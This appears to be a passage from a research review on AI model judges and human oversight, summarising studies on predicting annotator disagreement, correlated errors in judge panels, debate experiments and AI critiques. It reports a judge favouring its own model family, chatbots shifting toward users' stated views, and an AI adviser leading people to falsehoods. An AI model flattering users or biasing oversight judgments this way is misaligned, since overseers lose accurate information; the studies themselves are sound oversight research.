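A model judge that could predict when people will disagree could warn the overseer about those cases. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can do this for hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. They gave models the annotation guidelines, told them to consider possible disagreement, and asked what share of annotators would choose a given label.

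The study compared ordinary chat models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as math. The table shows the average error on items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority, when the prompt contained no example items.

| Task | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | Model trained for long reasoning |
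|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 27.2 points | 20.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Chat models that reasoned step by step did best on every task. Models trained for long reasoning did worse but still beat immediate answers on four of the five tasks. When Ni and colleagues added five example items to the prompt, these models did worse than immediate answers on four of the five. Making them reason for longer rarely helped.

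The type of training therefore seems to matter more than reasoning itself. Ni and colleagues examined 40 items on which models trained for long reasoning and chat models gave different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, the long-reasoning models focused on the guidelines and treated everyone as applying them the same way. The chat models gave more weight to differences in people's backgrounds.

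Every average error in the table is larger than 16.7 points. Someone who always guessed 50 percent would never have been off by more than that, because the minority share on these items was between a third and a half. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models did not know that the items were divisive, and a constant guess could never identify divisive items. But the models also did poorly on a random sample of chatbot preferences, where the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged only 0.14 to 0.18.

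These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may do better, but a later test gives some reason to doubt it, although most of its judges were older models too. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a test in which seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, with one story in each pair from a model trained to reason and the other from a model without that training. The students hardly agreed (alpha averaged 0.07), and 55.2 percent of their votes for the better story went to the reasoning models. A combination of five model judges favored the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs.

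The students could not choose a tie, so some of their disagreement may have been indifference. The model judge also scored each story separately, and converting those scores into winners makes a small lead look like a firm preference. Neither point explains the results for DeepSeek's models. The students chose DeepSeek's reasoning model only 42.9 percent of the time, while the judge chose it in 95 percent of pairs. Yet the judge had passed an earlier check, in which its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with average human ratings of other stories. A judge's scores can therefore track average ratings fairly well without showing how much readers differ.

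### Panels of model judges

Developers sometimes use several model judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's average error as

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

where $K$ is the number of judges, $\varepsilon$ is each judge's error rate, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 10 percent, one judge has a variance of 0.09. Three independent judges reduce it to 0.03, but three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduce it only to 0.078. In the study's tests, which had right answers, the best panel of three was correct 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

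When model judges disagree, the causes may differ from those of human disagreement. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that judges of psychological safety differed systematically, and that one of them favored replies from its own family of models. A split between such judges could reflect their developers' training choices rather than different clinical philosophies.

Letting judges talk to each other can remove the disagreement that remains. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs, showed them a debate, and had them deliberate in groups of three. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, the minority's rate rose to 53.8 percent and the groups became less accurate. Without that requirement, minority judges gave up correct answers more often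 than wrong ones. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up wrong answers more often, though in panels of three the difference could have been due to chance.

### Training a judge to predict the split

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model judge to predict the probability that a person would prefer answer B to answer A. If 70 percent of people prefer B, the ideal prediction is 0.7. Training on soft labels has the same aim, but this judge writes its prediction as text and can include its reasoning.

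One of their methods needs only a single vote per comparison. The judge predicts a probability $p$, and the vote $y$ is 1 for B and 0 for A. The judge then earns a reward of

$$R = 1-(p-y)^2$$

If the true share is $p^*$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the prediction $p$ is $2(p^*-p)$, so the expected reward is highest when the prediction equals the true share. If 70 percent of people prefer B, a prediction of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a prediction of 1, which reports only the majority's choice, earns 0.70.

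Li and colleagues compared this with imitation, in which the judge learns to write the share found among ten votes. Both methods used 50,000 votes, with imitation using ten votes on each of 5,000 comparisons and the other method using one vote on each of 50,000. The table shows results for a small open model, Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Mean squared error | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
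| No training, step-by-step reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% |
| No training, output probabilities rescaled | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Imitation of ten-vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Reward from single votes | 0.076 | 87.1% |

The reward method worked best, so collecting one vote on many comparisons was a better use of the budget than many votes on a few. However, an error of 0.076 means a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Random variation in the ten-vote shares used for testing can account for at most 0.025 of that error.

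Li and colleagues generated these votes with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona each time. The results show that a judge can learn a given distribution of votes, but the personas may not disagree the way people do. On a separate dataset, the trained judge matched human choices 73.2 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. That figure doesn't measure how well the judge predicted disagreement between people.

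### Agreement from reading the same text

Critiques can also change how much human overseers agree. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a conference paper that four reviewers rated 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from a single AI-written critique of it gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have corrected some reviewers' mistakes, or it may have drawn everyone's attention to the same few points. The ratings can't show which, because nobody knows the paper's true merit.

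In the same study, an AI read the original reviewers' written critiques and inferred their ratings. It inferred two 6s and two 8s, although one reviewer had given a 3. Either the AI misread that reviewer's text or the text did not convey how strongly the reviewer objected. This is a single paper, but it shows that strong dissent can be lost when an AI infers ratings from written critiques.

Suggested labels have a similar influence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved toward the model's. Scoring models against these labels instead of unassisted ones raised F1 by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A developer who evaluated a model this way could mistake its influence on annotators for accuracy.

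Factual questions let researchers separate influence from accuracy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Some sessions had one AI adviser, who argued for a position that was true about half the time, while others had two AI debaters who took opposite sides. Carro and colleagues held similar debates about little-known developments in science and technology, and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

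The table combines their published results. The last column is a rough calculation of how often two judges would agree if all the claims were equally difficult.

| What the judges read | Correct, before and after | Two judges agree, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: adviser arguing for the truth | 62% → 84% | 53% → 73% |
| COVID-19: adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% → 37% | 52% → 53% |
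| COVID-19: debate | 63% → 70% | 53% → 58% |
| Science and technology: debate | 41% → 58% | 52% → 51% |

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy here. The adviser who argued for a falsehood moved the majority from the truth to the falsehood, but the level of agreement hardly changed. In the science and technology debates, accuracy rose by 16 points without any rise in agreement. Across all single-adviser sessions, the share of people on the adviser's side grew from 50 to 73 percent, but overall accuracy did not improve because the adviser was wrong about as often as right.

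Human judges resisted false advice to some extent. When the adviser contradicted their first answer, 75 percent of those who had been wrong accepted the correction, while 51 percent of those who had been right gave up the correct answer. But an overseer who saw only the final answers could not tell whether the judges had been corrected or misled.

In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts first rated teaching videos on their own, then could revise their scores after seeing AI ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Other projects could use this design to check whether experts agree because they copy the AI. If they move toward the wrong ratings as readily as toward the genuine ones, their agreement comes from copying.

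### Asking for both sides

A critic can present more than one side. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that when reasonable people hold conflicting values, a model should point out the conflict instead of playing it down. A developer could ask the critic for the best case for and against the reply about the crisis line. An overseer would then learn that some psychiatrists insist on a disclaimer.

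The debate experiments offer some support. In both, people became more accurate after reading two opposing arguments, but not after hearing from a single adviser. However, one side was always true and the other false, so the experiments did not test whether opposing critiques help an overseer recognize a conflict of values or estimate how many people hold each view. Two sides would also have been too few to represent the three psychiatrists.

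The critic may also leave out the opposing view. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to research showing that chatbots tend to agree with the views their users express. If two overseers reveal opposite opinions before asking for a critique, each may receive one that supports their own. In a small test on contested questions, two chatbots often shifted toward the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for the change.

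A model can also write a persuasive case for a view that almost nobody holds, so the overseer needs to know how many people hold each view as well as the arguments for it. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical philosophy before they begin, and that developers keep the ratings for each philosophy separate. A critic could then write one critique for each philosophy and include how many experts support it. Jafari and colleagues also recommend that a person review replies on which the experts disagree. They have not tested either recommendation.

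Keeping judges' votes separate need not make oversight less accurate. After debates run by Carro and colleagues, 63.0 percent of one group of human judges had the right answer. The figure was 62.2 percent after the judges discussed the debate with one another. Combining separate votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65.3 percent, the best result of any method Carro and colleagues tried with people. It also leaves a record of who dissented.
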